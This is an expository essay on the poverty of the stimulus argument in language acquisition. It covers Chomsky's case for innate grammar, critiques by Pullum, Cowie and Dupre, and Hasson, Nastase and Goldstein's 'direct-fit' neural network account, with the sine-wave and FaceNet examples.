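# The poverty of the stimulus argument and the claim that children's sensory data is rich enough to learn from by direct fitting

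## What a child has to learn, and what it has to learn from

According to the poverty of the stimulus argument, the speech children hear does not settle which grammar they should end up with, so part of what they come to know of their first language must come from the children themselves. The American linguist Noam Chomsky developed the argument from the 1950s onwards, and it became the main argument for the view that some of human language is innate. It has always had critics. Among the more recent are the neuroscientists Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein, who argue in *Direct-fit to nature* (2020) that children's input is rich, and that a brain can fit itself to that input much as an artificial neural network does, without working out the rules behind it.

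The dispute depends on a few terms, such as "grammar", "evidence" and "innate", that have narrower meanings here than in conversation. People on different sides have also used some of them differently. In *Poverty of the Stimulus Without Tears*, a guide for non-specialists, the linguist Lisa Pearl (2021) attributes a fair share of the ill feeling in the field to these differences in usage.

### What speakers know

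Linguists use "grammar" to mean the system in a speaker's mind that determines which sentences are possible and how they are structured. Speakers cannot recite this system, so linguists infer it from which sentences people accept or reject and how they interpret them. Howard Lasnik and Jeffrey Lidz (2016), in *The Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus*, quote Chomsky's 1955 description of the problem: a speaker has encountered only a limited set of utterances, yet can produce any number of new ones that other speakers immediately accept, and can tell whether a sentence is possible even if nobody has ever said it to them.

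*Innateness and Language*, an encyclopedia entry by the philosopher Gabe Dupre, gives an example. From "Selim will sell his car", English speakers can form the question "What will Selim sell?" They also accept "Selim will sell his car and his bike", but nobody asks "What will Selim sell his car and?" English speakers reject this question even though its meaning is clear (what else, besides the car, is Selim selling?) and it seems to be formed the same way as the first one. Hardly any of them can remember a parent or teacher telling them not to say it.

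Children have some knowledge of this sort very early. The word "he" can refer to the Turtle in "While he was dancing, the Ninja Turtle ate pizza", but not in "He ate pizza while the Ninja Turtle was dancing". The psycholinguists Stephen Crain and Cecile McKee tested whether small children know this, in a 1985 experiment that Lasnik and Lidz describe. An experimenter used toys to act out a story in which the Turtle ate pizza while dancing and another character did not eat any. A puppet then summed up the story with one of the two sentences, and the child told the puppet whether it was right. A child who let "he" mean the Turtle in the second sentence would have called that sentence true. Children as young as three accepted the first sentence and overwhelmingly rejected the second. So they knew the limit on the pronoun, though the experiment does not show how they came to know it.

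### Several rules for the same examples

Many rules produce the sequence 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, and they don't all give the same next number. Most people continue it with 32, because each number is twice the one before. A rule that repeats the five numbers forever gives 1. Another rule counts the most regions you can make in a circle by marking points on its edge and joining every pair with a straight line. One to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six give 31. For any sixth number, there is a formula that gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then that number.

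This is underdetermination, which means that the data fit more than one rule and don't show which one is right. In the case of language, Lasnik and Lidz claim that any finite set of sentences is compatible with infinitely many languages, yet people who grew up hearing different sentences agree about nearly all the new ones they hear.

More data helps a learner choose between two rules only if the rules make different predictions about it. A sixth term would rule out either the doubling rule or the circle rule, but repeating the first five a million times would rule out neither. Similarly, every ordinary question a child hears, such as "What will Selim sell?", is consistent both with a grammar that forbids "What will Selim sell his car and?" and with one that allows it. A larger sample is more likely to include something that separates the two grammars, but the amount a child hears doesn't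 settle whether it does.

Someone who answers "32" has seen nothing that counts against 31. They chose 32 because of a preference they already had, presumably for short, familiar rules. Such a preference is an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner favour one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. Every learner needs one. The artificial intelligence textbook section *7.6 Limitations* sets out the general case. Suppose that a learner has to sort things into two classes by ten yes-or-no features. If the learner sees the correct class for 1,000 of the 1,024 possible combinations of features, each of the other 24 could still belong to either class. That leaves 2²⁴ rules, nearly 17 million, that agree perfectly with everything the learner has seen. For any one of the unseen combinations, exactly half of those rules give one answer and half give the other, so a learner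 with no preference among rules has no reason to choose either answer. The most common preference is for the simplest rule that fits, although which rule counts as simplest depends on the language used to write the rules.

We cannot tell from a child's data alone whether they underdetermine its grammar. Pearl lists four things to specify: which grammar is correct, which alternatives the child considers, what the child hears, and how much of that it can make use of. The fourth matters for a sentence like "I thought I saw what this penguin did", which has a clause inside a clause inside a clause. If a two-year-old cannot yet follow sentences of that depth, they are effectively missing from its input, however often its parents say them. People who appear to disagree about whether the input is poor may actually disagree about any of these four points.

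Early discussions emphasized slips of the tongue and half-finished sentences, which can mislead a learner. This problem is separate from that of several grammars fitting the same sentences, which a child could face even after hearing only perfect English.

### Kinds of evidence

Linguists classify the evidence a child could use to choose between grammars in two ways. Positive evidence shows that a sentence is possible, and negative evidence shows that a sentence is not possible. Direct evidence is an example of the construction at issue, while indirect evidence is something the child has to infer from related constructions or from what they never hear.

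Pearl's example is the position of question words in English. English speakers say "I saw what this penguin did", with "what" at the front of its clause, and not "I saw this penguin did what". A child who hears the first sentence has direct positive evidence about where "what" can go. If the child says the second and a parent replies "No, honey, you can't say that", the reply is direct negative evidence. Parents do not often correct children this way, and children seem to take little notice when they do.

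Parents also repeat the child's meaning in the correct form, as in "Right, you saw what this penguin did". Psychologists call this a recast. It can serve as indirect negative evidence if the child realises that the parent was replacing its sentence rather than carrying on the conversation. Never hearing a form can also be evidence. A child who has heard thousands of such clauses, and never one with "what" left at the end, might conclude that English does not allow it there. But any one child never hears most grammatical sentences, so it needs some way to tell which of the sentences it hasn't heard are ungrammatical.

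Indirect evidence can also be positive. Xiulin Yang, Arianna Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models*, give the example of sentences like "That book, I liked", which put a phrase at the front for emphasis. A child might learn something about them from questions like "Which book did you like?", which also move a phrase to the front.

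Linguists disagree about cases where children have little direct evidence, because nobody corrects them and examples of the construction that would decide between grammars are rare or absent. According to Yang and colleagues, nativists, who hold that children need innate knowledge of language, argue that children in these cases must rely mainly on indirect positive evidence, which is compatible with more than one grammar.

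### Innate, and innate for what

If the data do not determine what a child concludes, something in the child does. This bias need not be innate. It only has to be in place before the child learns the thing in question, and Pearl points out that the child may have picked it up from earlier experience. A three-year-old working out which noun a pronoun refers to, for example, already knows a great deal about nouns. But that earlier learning also needs explaining, and the explanation eventually reaches something the child did not learn. Kittens must lack some of what the child starts with, because they also hear plenty of English and do not learn it.

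"Innate" is used here in the sense Dupre adopts, where a trait is innate to the extent that its structure does not come from the learner picking up features of its surroundings. An innate trait need not be present at birth. Adult teeth, for example, arrive years later, although children do not learn to grow them.

Hardly anyone denies that children bring something innate to language. The philosopher W. V. Quine, a critic of Chomsky's account, wrote in 1969 that the behaviourist is "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms", a remark that Pearl quotes with approval. The dispute is over whether these mechanisms are specific to language. A domain-specific bias applies only to language. An example would be an innate restriction on which parts of a sentence a question can ask about, which would rule out "What will Selim sell his car and?" A domain-general bias applies to learning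 of any kind. A preference for short rules is domain-general because it works on number sequences as well as on sentences. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, whom Dupre treats as a leading opponent of linguistic nativism, credits children with innate abilities to find patterns, follow attention, read other people's intentions and cooperate, none of which is specific to language.

Universal grammar is the hypothesised innate, language-specific knowledge that limits which grammars a child considers. Some writers use the term for any innate equipment that language learning needs, and almost everyone accepts universal grammar in that sense. Pearl observes that a single piece of innate, language-specific knowledge would be enough to make the nativists about language right, while their opponents have to show, for every case, that children can manage without any. The nativist claim can therefore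 be correct even if children have very little of this knowledge.

### Neural networks

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A straight line on a graph has two parameters, its slope and height. The network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, which sets how strongly one unit's output affects the next unit. These weights make up most of the network's parameters. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes on a result that depends on the total. Even a toy network that Hasson and colleagues built to predict one number from another had 902 units and about 180,600 weights. The weights typically start at random values, so the first outputs are useless. Training means giving the network an example, measuring how far its output is from the desired one, changing each weight slightly in the direction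 that would have reduced the error, and repeating this over thousands or billions of examples. Nobody writes the rule that produced the examples into the network, and after training there may be no single place in it where a person could read that rule.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict missing or following words from their context, and the text itself supplies the right answers. Like any other learner, a network has inductive biases. Countless settings of its weights could reproduce the same examples, and which one it reaches depends on how its designers connected the units and trained the network.

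Hasson and colleagues put brains in the same family as artificial neural networks, with synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, acting as the weights. They count over 100 trillion adjustable synapses in a human brain. They grant that artificial networks are an extreme simplification of biological ones, which differ in their wiring and chemistry and in having a body to act with.

### Three views

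Chomsky and many linguists after him argue that children could not acquire their grammar from the speech they hear through general-purpose learning alone. They conclude that children must have some innate knowledge or constraint specific to language.

Hasson and colleagues hold that "the input is not impoverished" and that a network as large as the brain can fit densely sampled experience directly. In their view, the network can then handle new cases based on how close they are to old ones, without an explicit model of the rules that produced the data.

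Other researchers think learning depends more on the learner's biases, but deny that those biases have to be about language. They argue that a general learner with mild biases can learn even complex rules about sentence structure from indirect evidence, a view that *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) associates with constructivist and usage-based linguistics.

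## Chomsky's argument that children's input cannot determine a grammar

Chomsky's early writing on how children learn language is much more about what they end up knowing than what they hear. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), he attacked the psychologist B. F. Skinner's attempt to explain speech as a set of responses strengthened by rewards from other people. Chomsky objected that people constantly understand new sentences that don't resemble familiar ones in any simple way. He argued that they must rely on a grammar, which each child has to construct. Because all normal children construct comparable grammars very quickly and largely regardless of intelligence, he suggested that humans are "somehow specially designed" for the task.

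This is not yet the poverty of the stimulus argument, because it doesn't claim that the child's evidence is insufficient. In 1959 Chomsky counted corrections by other speakers as part of that evidence, though he and his followers later ruled them out. The historian of linguistics Margaret Thomas (2002), in *Development of the concept of "the poverty of the stimulus"*, found that as late as 1962 he described the input as "a sufficiently large and representative set of utterances".

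In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky described the data available to children as narrow in extent and poor in quality. He also sketched a learner that starts with a set of possible grammars, a way to work out what each one implies about a given sentence, and a measure for ranking those that fit what it has heard. Chomsky thought the main task was to keep the set of possible grammars small, since with too many candidates no ranking would pick out the right one.

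Lasnik and Lidz quote Chomsky's examples of rules he thought no human language could have: forming questions by reversing the order of the words, by swapping the odd-numbered words with the even-numbered ones, or by putting a marker in the exact middle of the sentence. A computer could apply any of these rules without being able to identify a noun. The rules that languages do have apply to phrases, whatever their length or contents. Chomsky called this property structure dependence, and he argued that children must expect it before they start learning.

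### "The man who is tall is happy"

The usual illustration is the English yes-or-no question. From "The man is happy", English speakers form "Is the man happy?" A child who notices the pattern could put it down to either of two rules:

- move the first "is" to the front of the sentence;
- move the "is" of the main clause to the front of the sentence.

The two rules give the same question for any statement with only one "is". "The man who is tall is happy" has two. The first is in the clause "who is tall", which identifies the man, and the second is in the main clause. Moving the first gives "Is the man who tall is happy?", which no English speaker accepts. Moving the second gives "Is the man who is tall happy?"

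A child might also try a rule that moves the last "is". That happens to work here but fails when a second clause follows the main one, as in a type of sentence used in *The Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Laurence and Margolis, 2001).

| Statement | Move the first "is" | Move the last "is" | Move the main-clause "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man is happy. | Is the man happy? | Is the man happy? | Is the man happy? |
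| The man who is tall is happy. | Is the man who tall is happy? (not English) | Is the man who is tall happy? | Is the man who is tall happy? |
| The man is happy now that the storm is over. | Is the man happy now that the storm is over? | Is the man is happy now that the storm over? (not English) | Is the man happy now that the storm is over? |

Counting words from the start does not help either, because the subject of a sentence can be as long as the speaker likes.

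More questions like "Is the man happy?" would not help a child reject the rule that moves the first "is". The child needs a question whose subject contains a verb like "is", such as "Is the man who is tall happy?" In *Reflections on Language* (1975), Chomsky asserted that a person may go through a considerable part of life without meeting such a question. He gave no counts, and linguists have argued ever since about how often these questions occur. In 1971, he had also predicted that a child who had never heard one would still get it right at the first attempt.

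Even a child who hears a question that rules out always moving the first "is" can't tell from it which rule is correct. Lasnik and Lidz, following the linguist Robert Freidin, point out that the question also fits a looser rule that lets speakers move any "is" they like, which produces both the correct question and the incorrect one. No correct question can show that the incorrect one is impossible, so the child also needs some form of negative evidence. Dupre replies that this is a different argument from Chomsky's, which was that children lack evidence against the rule of moving the first "is". A child who has heard the deciding question has that evidence. Dupre adds that a general learning process might treat the form people use as a reason to reject the form they don't.

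The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a simpler objection in an exchange published in 1980. He said no sane person would propose the rule about the first "is". Chomsky agreed, and answered that this was the fact he wanted to explain. The rule requires only the notions of a word and of coming first, so an unprejudiced learner ought to try it early. If nobody does, people must already have a preference against it. Putnam's remark doesn't count against such a preference, but it leaves open whether the preference is specific to language.

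### The argument in steps

The earliest use of the phrase "the poverty of the stimulus" that Thomas found is in Chomsky's *Rules and Representations* (1980), but Lasnik and Lidz trace it to a 1978 text. Chomsky presented the argument as a version of one he found in Socrates and Descartes, that people know things unlike anything they have experienced.

The linguists Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz, who are critics of the argument, divided it into steps in 2002, and Dupre separates out a further one about language. Applied to English questions, it runs as follows:

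1. Children acquire the rule that moves the main-clause "is".
2. Nearly all the questions they hear fit other rules equally well, including the one that moves the first "is".
3. Certain sentences would separate the right rule from the others.
4. Children hear too few of those sentences to rely on them, or none at all.
5. General-purpose learning from what they do hear would therefore not lead every child to the right rule.
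6. So something innate in the child favours the right rule.
7. That innate contribution is specific to language.

Linguists have to establish the first step by studying adults, and a critic can deny that adults know any such rule. The fourth step is a claim about recordings of speech to children. The fifth step depends on how powerful general-purpose learning is, which nobody knew in 1975 and people still dispute. Only the last two steps are about innateness, and the seventh does not follow from the sixth.

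According to Dupre, a single child who learns the right rule without having heard the deciding sentences is enough to support the argument, even if other children hear them daily. An average over many families would therefore not settle step 4.

### What the input lacks

Chomsky and his followers have pointed to several shortcomings in what children hear, and a reply that addresses one may not address the others.

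In the 1960s Chomsky often mentioned the false starts, fragments and slips of the tongue in the speech children hear. Psychologists then recorded parents and found that their speech to children is better formed than many linguists had assumed. Thomas reports that by 1980 Chomsky was distinguishing the "degeneracy" of the input, meaning these errors, from its "poverty", and treating only the poverty as essential to his argument.

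A stronger version of the argument, which linguists have called the logical problem of language acquisition, relies on children getting no reliable negative evidence, such as correction when they say something ungrammatical. Defenders of this version don't have to show that some type of sentence is rare in children's input. One example is the ban on "What will Selim sell his car and?" Dupre adds that restrictions of this kind appear in every language linguists have examined, and that it is hard to think of anything like them elsewhere in the mind. The argument's weak point is that a learner might treat never hearing a form as evidence against it, as in Bayesian models of learning.

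The question about the tall man belongs to a version of the argument in which grammatical sentences could show children the right rule, but children don't hear them often enough. This version is the easiest to test and to refute, because anyone can search transcripts for those sentences.

Chomsky's 1959 point about the speed and uniformity of language learning has also held up. Dupre cites work on Kaluli speakers in Papua New Guinea, who do not treat infants as partners in conversation because they believe infants understand nothing. Samoan caregivers do not usually hold extended conversations with infants either. There is no evidence that children in either community learn to speak later or less well. Presumably they overhear a great deal of adult talk, so these cases count mainly against the idea that children need speech tailored to them. Deaf children whose families do not sign have no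 language to copy at all, yet they invent gesture systems that share many structural properties with spoken languages. This is evidence that the learner contributes a lot, but it doesn't show what the contribution is. A good general-purpose learner might also arrive at the same result in very different homes.

### Do children ever move the wrong verb?

For years no experiment supported Chomsky's statement that children never say things like "Is the man who tall is happy?" Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama tested it in 1987 with 30 children aged three to almost six. An experimenter showed each child a picture and gave an instruction such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy." The child then put the question to a doll of Jabba the Hutt, the *Star Wars* character. The instruction had both verbs in their ordinary places, so the child had to decide how to form the question.

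The younger half of the children got about six in ten questions wrong, and the older half about one in five. They often added an extra "is", as in "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?", or started again halfway through with "is he happy?" But no child said "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?", which would result from moving the first "is".

So the children made plenty of mistakes, but not the one that the rule about the first "is" predicts. Thomas points out that children not saying the missing form does not establish that they would recognise it as ungrammatical. A three-year-old has also had three years of English, so the result fits both a child who never considered the wrong rule and one who had considered it and given it up by then. Lasnik and Lidz make the same complaint about a different experiment with preschool children.

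The linguists Takahashi and Lidz tried to get around this by controlling the input completely. As Lasnik and Lidz describe the work, they invented a miniature language of meaningless words, with no intonation to mark its phrases. The only clue to the phrases was that words in the same phrase tended to appear and disappear together. In one version of the language, some sentences moved a phrase to a new position. Adults who had listened for 36 minutes, and 18-month-old infants who had listened for two, could tell new sentences with a moved phrase from sentences in which the moved words did not form a phrase. Takahashi and Lidz then removed every example of movement from the language, and adults and infants still made the distinction.

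Lasnik and Lidz conclude that the learners supplied the knowledge that only phrases can move. They are right that it did not come from the invented language. But the infants had already heard a real language for a year and a half, and the adults for far longer. Both groups may have learned from that language to expect only phrases to move, in which case they had the bias before the experiment but were not born with it.

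### Strings of words and what they can mean

Many of Chomsky's defenders think a grammar should not be judged by whether it allows the right strings of words, which is the test used so far. Robert Berwick, Paul Pietroski, Beracah Yankama and Chomsky argued in *Poverty of the Stimulus Revisited* (2011) that a theory of acquisition has to explain which structures and meanings a speaker can give to a string.

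Chomsky's *Poverty of Stimulus* (2012) illustrates the difference with the question "Can young children who work hard write stories?" English speakers take this to be about whether the children can write stories. Moving "can" to the front of a different statement, "Young children who can work hard write stories", produces the same string of words. Derived that way, the question would mean "Do young children who are able to work hard write stories?", but English speakers can't interpret it that way.

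A grammar with the wrong rule would therefore allow this grammatical string but give it an extra meaning that it cannot have. A learner who accepted exactly the right strings could still have the wrong grammar. Chomsky studies the procedure in a speaker's mind that builds sentences, rather than the set of sentences it produces, because different procedures can produce the same set.

This raises the standard for anyone who answers the argument with statistics. A program that finds "Is the man who is tall happy?" more probable than "Is the man who tall is happy?" has ranked two strings, but it may not represent which verb the "is" came from. The restatement also changes what should count as the child's data, which partly helps Chomsky's critics. If a child can often guess from the situation what a speaker means, the child is learning from pairs of strings and meanings, and these pairs can rule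 out grammars that the strings alone leave open.

Chomsky also argues that a statistical learner that got English questions right would presumably learn an invented language in which speakers move the first verb. He asks why, in that case, such a rule isn't common among the world's languages. An innate restriction would explain this, but so might a history in which languages gradually came to suit human memory and communication. Dupre describes the historical explanation as popular among critics of nativism, but notes that it has trouble with very young languages, such as the sign language that deaf children in Nicaragua developed, because they have had little time to adapt.

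### From some bias to a bias about language

Even if every step up to the sixth is correct, children may not have any innate knowledge specific to language. Chomsky himself allowed in 1971, in a passage that Lasnik and Lidz quote, that his grammatical principles might be "special cases of more general principles of mind".

Chomsky prefers the stronger conclusion because of the concepts each rule uses. The rule he thinks children ignore uses only serial order, which people also need for counting and recognising patterns. The rule they adopt refers to main clauses and auxiliaries, the small class of verbs like "is" and "can" that move in questions. Dupre explains that if a child has to assume from the beginning that the rule picks out the main auxiliary, that assumption is about language, unless the child could have got those categories from what it hears.

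The philosopher Fiona Cowie rejected this inference in *What's Within?* (1999), writing in a passage quoted by Laurence and Margolis that the argument "fails abysmally on both empirical and conceptual grounds". One of her objections is that the same reasoning would imply an innate faculty for curry. People learn what a curry is from examples, without being told which dishes are not curries, even though the examples fit endless other categories. Since it would be absurd to infer an innate faculty in this case, she argued, the corresponding inference about grammar must be flawed too. She also described a position called enlightened empiricism, whose supporters accept that children need constraints specific to language but deny that these are innate, since children could have learned them earlier.

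Laurence and Margolis defend the argument as one against "empiricist learners", by which they mean learners with no innate knowledge or biases specific to any one domain. Such a learner can still prefer simple and natural hypotheses, which may well be how people learn about curries. Their central premise is that this preference does not work for grammar, because the correct principles are typically no simpler or more natural than the alternatives. If that is true, learning about curries is not a good comparison for learning grammar.

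Most of their evidence is about how unnatural the correct principles are. English speakers turn "He seems happy" into "Does he seem happy?", so a child might well turn "She could go" into "Does she could go?" The psychologist Karin Stromswold looked for errors that would show children confusing auxiliaries with ordinary verbs and found none in 66,000 utterances by 14 children. All 23 English auxiliaries can be put in about 2.6 × 10²² different orders, but only 99 combinations of auxiliaries are grammatical.

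Laurence and Margolis give another example from Spanish. "Juan hizo arreglar el carro" means that Juan had someone fix the car, and adding "a Maria" at the end makes Maria the one who fixed it. "Juan hizo afeitar a Pedro" means that Juan had someone shave Pedro. Adding "a Maria" to that sentence should work the same way, but Spanish speakers reject it and use a different construction, "Juan hizo que Maria afeitase a Pedro".

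These examples show that the obvious generalisation is often wrong, but they are weaker evidence that only an innate, language-specific bias could keep children from making it. The enormous number is a count of word orders, as Laurence and Margolis acknowledge, and a learner that sorts auxiliaries into a few classes would never have to consider most of those orders individually. A cautious child who used auxiliaries only in patterns it had already heard would also avoid saying "Does she could go?" The defender can then ask how such a child comes to form questions about the man who is tall, if it has not heard similar ones.

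Enlightened empiricism is harder to dismiss, since an earlier stage of learning could in principle supply the constraint. A nativist can apply the numbered steps to that earlier stage too, asking what evidence the child had for the constraint and which alternatives fitted that evidence. The outcome depends on the constraint. It may be easy to learn that words form phrases, and much harder to learn that speakers cannot form a question about only one of the two items in "his car and his bike".

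Laurence and Margolis conclude that children are not empiricist learners, but this does not establish universal grammar. By their definition, a child with an innate system for reading other people's intentions would not be an empiricist learner, yet that child might have no innate knowledge of grammar. A nativist would still have to show that children could not learn grammar with the help of such systems.

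Chomsky has sometimes closed this gap by defining universal grammar broadly. In a reply in *Symposium on Margaret Boden, Mind as Machine*, he wrote that if people acquire language through some combination of mechanisms that evolved for more general purposes, then that combination is universal grammar, and anyone who proposes it accepts that universal grammar exists. But in his 2012 article he defined universal grammar as the genetic factors specific to language. Under that definition, universal grammar would be empty if general-purpose mechanisms were sufficient.

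### What universal grammar has been said to contain

Chomsky's theory in the 1960s included a large innate component. According to Dupre, the child in *Aspects* starts with knowledge of which kinds of rule are possible, a scheme for analysing sentences, a method for comparing the analysed sentences with each candidate grammar, and a measure for choosing the best candidate. Even so, the theory permitted so many grammars that it was unclear how a child could search through them.

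Linguists responded by making the innate part more specific and leaving less to the search. In *Rules and Representations*, Chomsky wrote that experience "fixes parameters in an intricate system of predetermined form". By the early 1980s he and others had developed this into the theory of principles and parameters. A principle is the same in every language, so no child has to learn it. A parameter is a choice that the innate system leaves open, and children learn a grammar by making these choices. For example, English puts a verb before its object and Japanese puts it after, and on this theory a child needs only a few sentences to find out which order its language uses.

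The theory simplifies the child's task by assuming that children are born with the full list of options, but it is harder to explain how that list evolved, because human language is recent by biological standards. It is also hard to see how an inborn choice about where to put the object would have helped our ancestors, since any one community uses only one of the settings.

Partly for this reason, Chomsky has worked since the 1990s, in what he calls the Minimalist Program, on accounts that assume a far smaller innate endowment. The core of the program is an operation called Merge, which takes two items and forms a set containing both. Merging "write" with "stories" gives the phrase "write stories". Merge can also combine an expression with a part of itself. From "John read which book" it gives "which book John read which book". Speakers pronounce only the first copy, which is why a question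 word can stand in one place and be understood in another. Chomsky suggests that in the ideal case Merge would be the only principle of universal grammar, and the rest would follow from general laws such as keeping computation to a minimum. He says this ideal is still very far from achievable.

This view gives structure dependence a new explanation. The sets that Merge builds have no order, and words acquire one only when the speaker has to pronounce or sign them one after another. A rule about moving the first "is" would then be impossible to state inside the grammar, where no word comes before another. The child would need only a system that has no access to word order, not an innate instruction to prefer phrases over word order.

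If this is right, much less of what children bring to language is specific to language, and part of the explanation comes from principles of efficient computation that no one claims are specific to it. The smaller system still has to account for the facts about Selim's car and the tall man. Dupre thinks no one has yet proven that it can do so without innate, language-specific information hidden in the store of words or in the systems that connect grammar to sound and meaning. There also seems to be evidence that word order affects how people compute the meaning of a sentence, which should not happen if order is added afterwards. Chomsky acknowledges that evidence but expects that linguists will turn out to have misinterpreted it.

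## Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein's argument that the input is rich enough to fit directly

*Direct-fit to nature*, published in *Neuron* in February 2020, is only partly about language. Hasson and colleagues wrote it mainly for other neuroscientists, to criticize the field's experimental methods. An experimenter usually varies a few features of a stimulus, holds everything else constant, and looks for a simple rule connecting those features to the brain's response. The rule is easy to understand but often predicts little outside the laboratory. Large neural networks trained on everyday photographs and text predict much more, although nobody can read a simple rule off their weights. Hasson and colleagues think the same is true of brains, and that the rules neuroscientists find in them often come from the design of the experiments.

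Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein trace part of this habit to Chomsky. If experience is as limited as he argued in 1965, a brain that copes with new situations must rely on rules, whether learned or inborn. To answer him, they need to show that rich data make rules unnecessary and that people receive such data. They spend most of the paper on the first claim and one paragraph on the second.

### Fitting without the rule

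Suppose you have twenty slightly inaccurate measurements of something that follows a parabola, y = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂x². Statistics textbooks describe three possible results of fitting a formula to these measurements. A straight line has too few parameters to follow the curve, so it underfits. A formula with the right three parameters recovers the parabola, which Hasson and colleagues call the ideal fit. A formula with dozens of parameters can overfit, passing through every point, errors included, and swinging wildly in between. Only the ideal fit can predict values far beyond the measurements, and only if the same parabola still holds there.

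An over-parameterized model has more adjustable numbers than it needs to reproduce its training examples, so the textbook account predicts that it will overfit. Hasson and colleagues reply that this account assumes few examples from a narrow range. When there are many examples spread over a wide range, a new case usually has training examples close by on every side, and a model can predict it well from them. They call the region that the training examples span the interpolation zone. Predicting a new case within this zone is called interpolation, and predicting one outside it is called extrapolation. The zone contains far more cases than the training set. Between −5 and 5, for example, there are infinitely many numbers that a model has never seen.

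The model also needs regularisation, which is anything in training, such as a preference for smooth curves, that steers it away from settings that match the examples but behave erratically between them. Otherwise, an over-parameterized model may memorise its examples and be useless for anything else. Regularised training can achieve what Hasson and colleagues call direct fit. It adjusts a very large number of parameters to densely sampled data, in small steps and towards some goal such as accurate prediction, without modelling the rules that produced the data. They took the name from "direct perception", the psychologist James Gibson's theory that animals pick up the information they need for action from what they see, without first reconstructing the scene. Critics found Gibson's theory vague because it had no working computational model, and Hasson and colleagues think neural networks now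 supply one.

A preference for smooth curves is an inductive bias, so direct fit still needs biases. The claim is that generic ones are enough. It is sensible to expect a curve to be smooth, but it is less clear what smoothness means for sentences. "Is the man who is tall happy?" and "Is the man who tall is happy?" differ only in the position of one word, yet only the first is grammatical English. A learner that treated similar strings of words as equally acceptable would get this wrong. Hasson and colleagues answer that a network develops an embedding space during training and can compare inputs by their positions in that space rather than as raw strings. Inputs that matter in the same way for the task end up close together. Whether interpolation works for grammar therefore depends on which inputs a network trained on ordinary speech places close together.

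### The sine wave

Hasson and colleagues demonstrate both the strength and the weakness of direct fit with the toy network mentioned earlier, which predicts one number, y, from another, x. It has one input unit, three layers of 300 units each, and one output unit. Every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, which gives about 180,600 weights. They trained the network on 10,000 examples from a sine wave, a curve that rises and falls regularly forever, with some random variation added. All the examples had x between −5 and 5. The network had about 18 weights for every example, which is far too many by the textbook account.

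They then tested the network on 10,000 new values of x between −15 and 15. From −5 to 5, its predictions were as good as those of the sine formula, which has a single adjustable parameter. Outside that range they were poor, because the network had not learned that the wave repeats.

Hasson and colleagues trained a second network to continue a wave over time. It was a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. Given 100 consecutive values of a new wave, it had to produce the next 100. The training waves had between 2.5 and 4.5 cycles per second, but none had exactly 3 or 4. The network succeeded at 3 and 4 cycles per second and failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6.

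So far the rule has done better than the network, because the rule works everywhere. Hasson and colleagues then imagine a world in which the sine wave holds only between −5 and 5 and the curve is irregular outside that range. To imitate this, they generated a curve with a random walk, in which each value is the last one plus a random step. They retrained the first network on 30,000 examples from −15 to 15, and it accurately predicted 30,000 new points across the whole range. The sine formula would be wrong over two-thirds of that range. Hasson and colleagues think that most of what a brain deals with is more like the irregular curve than the sine wave.

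The two imagined worlds agree between −5 and 5, so a learner can tell them apart only with examples from outside that range, though a few near x = 10 would be enough. The paper uses "dense sampling" to cover both having many examples and having examples from a wide range, and here the learner needs the wide range.

The demonstration also leaves open which curve grammar resembles. Some of grammar is irregular, such as which Spanish verbs allow which constructions. But English speakers reject questions like "What will Selim sell his car and?" whatever nouns they contain and however long they are, and this restriction looks more like the sine wave. If so, a network that has only fitted its training sentences could make mistakes on sentences unlike them.

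### Five conditions for success

A large network can also fit data that contain no pattern to learn. Hasson and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which Zhang and co-workers trained a network to name the objects in photographs after shuffling the labels at random. The network learned close to 100 per cent of the shuffled labels but could not name the objects in new photographs. When it was trained on the same photographs with the correct labels, it again learned nearly all of them, and it could also name objects in photographs it had not seen. The network and the training method were identical, so the difference must have come from the data.

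From this they draw up five requirements for an over-parameterized model to generalise:

1. The world has a stable structure. Faces change slowly enough for people to recognise each other for years. If everyone swapped features from time to time, recognising faces would be much harder.
2. The learner samples that world densely and widely. A network that has only seen faces from the front will do badly with profiles.
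3. The network encodes its input in many dimensions. It spreads each feature of the world over many units, and each unit helps to encode many features, so similar inputs produce similar patterns of activity.
4. Training has a suitable objective, which is the score it tries to improve. There is an astronomical number of ways to sort 10,000 photographs of faces into groups, and only a few, such as sorting them by person or by age, are useful.
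5. Training includes effective regularisation.

Only the second is about the amount and variety of the learner's data, and it is the one that conflicts with Chomsky's argument about grammar. The last three describe the learner, and Hasson and colleagues accept that evolution may have shaped all of them in the brain.

### Recognising faces

Their most developed example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network from 2015. Each photograph enters it as 145,200 numbers, three colour values for each point in a 220 by 220 grid. The network reduces these to 128 numbers, which give the face a position in its embedding space. Training moves pictures of the same person closer together in that space and keeps pictures of different people a minimum distance apart. The network has 140 million parameters and was trained on 200 million pictures of 8 million people. It could then recognise people who were not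 in the training set, with 95 to 99 per cent accuracy on standard tests. Hasson and colleagues' explanation is that the training faces were so many and so varied that almost any new face lies among them.

On this account, a network's abilities should shrink with its training set. The same network trained only on Western faces does worse on East Asian ones. This resembles the "other-race effect" in people, who find it harder to tell apart faces from groups they rarely see. People don't see 8 million faces, and Jenkins, Dowsett and Burton (2018), in *How many faces do people know?*, combined tests of recall and recognition to estimate that people know about 5,000 on average. Hasson and colleagues predict that FaceNet would perform more like a person if it were trained on 5,000 people and a few million pictures. Trained on only 20 people, it should recognise new pictures of those 20 but be of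 little use for anyone else.

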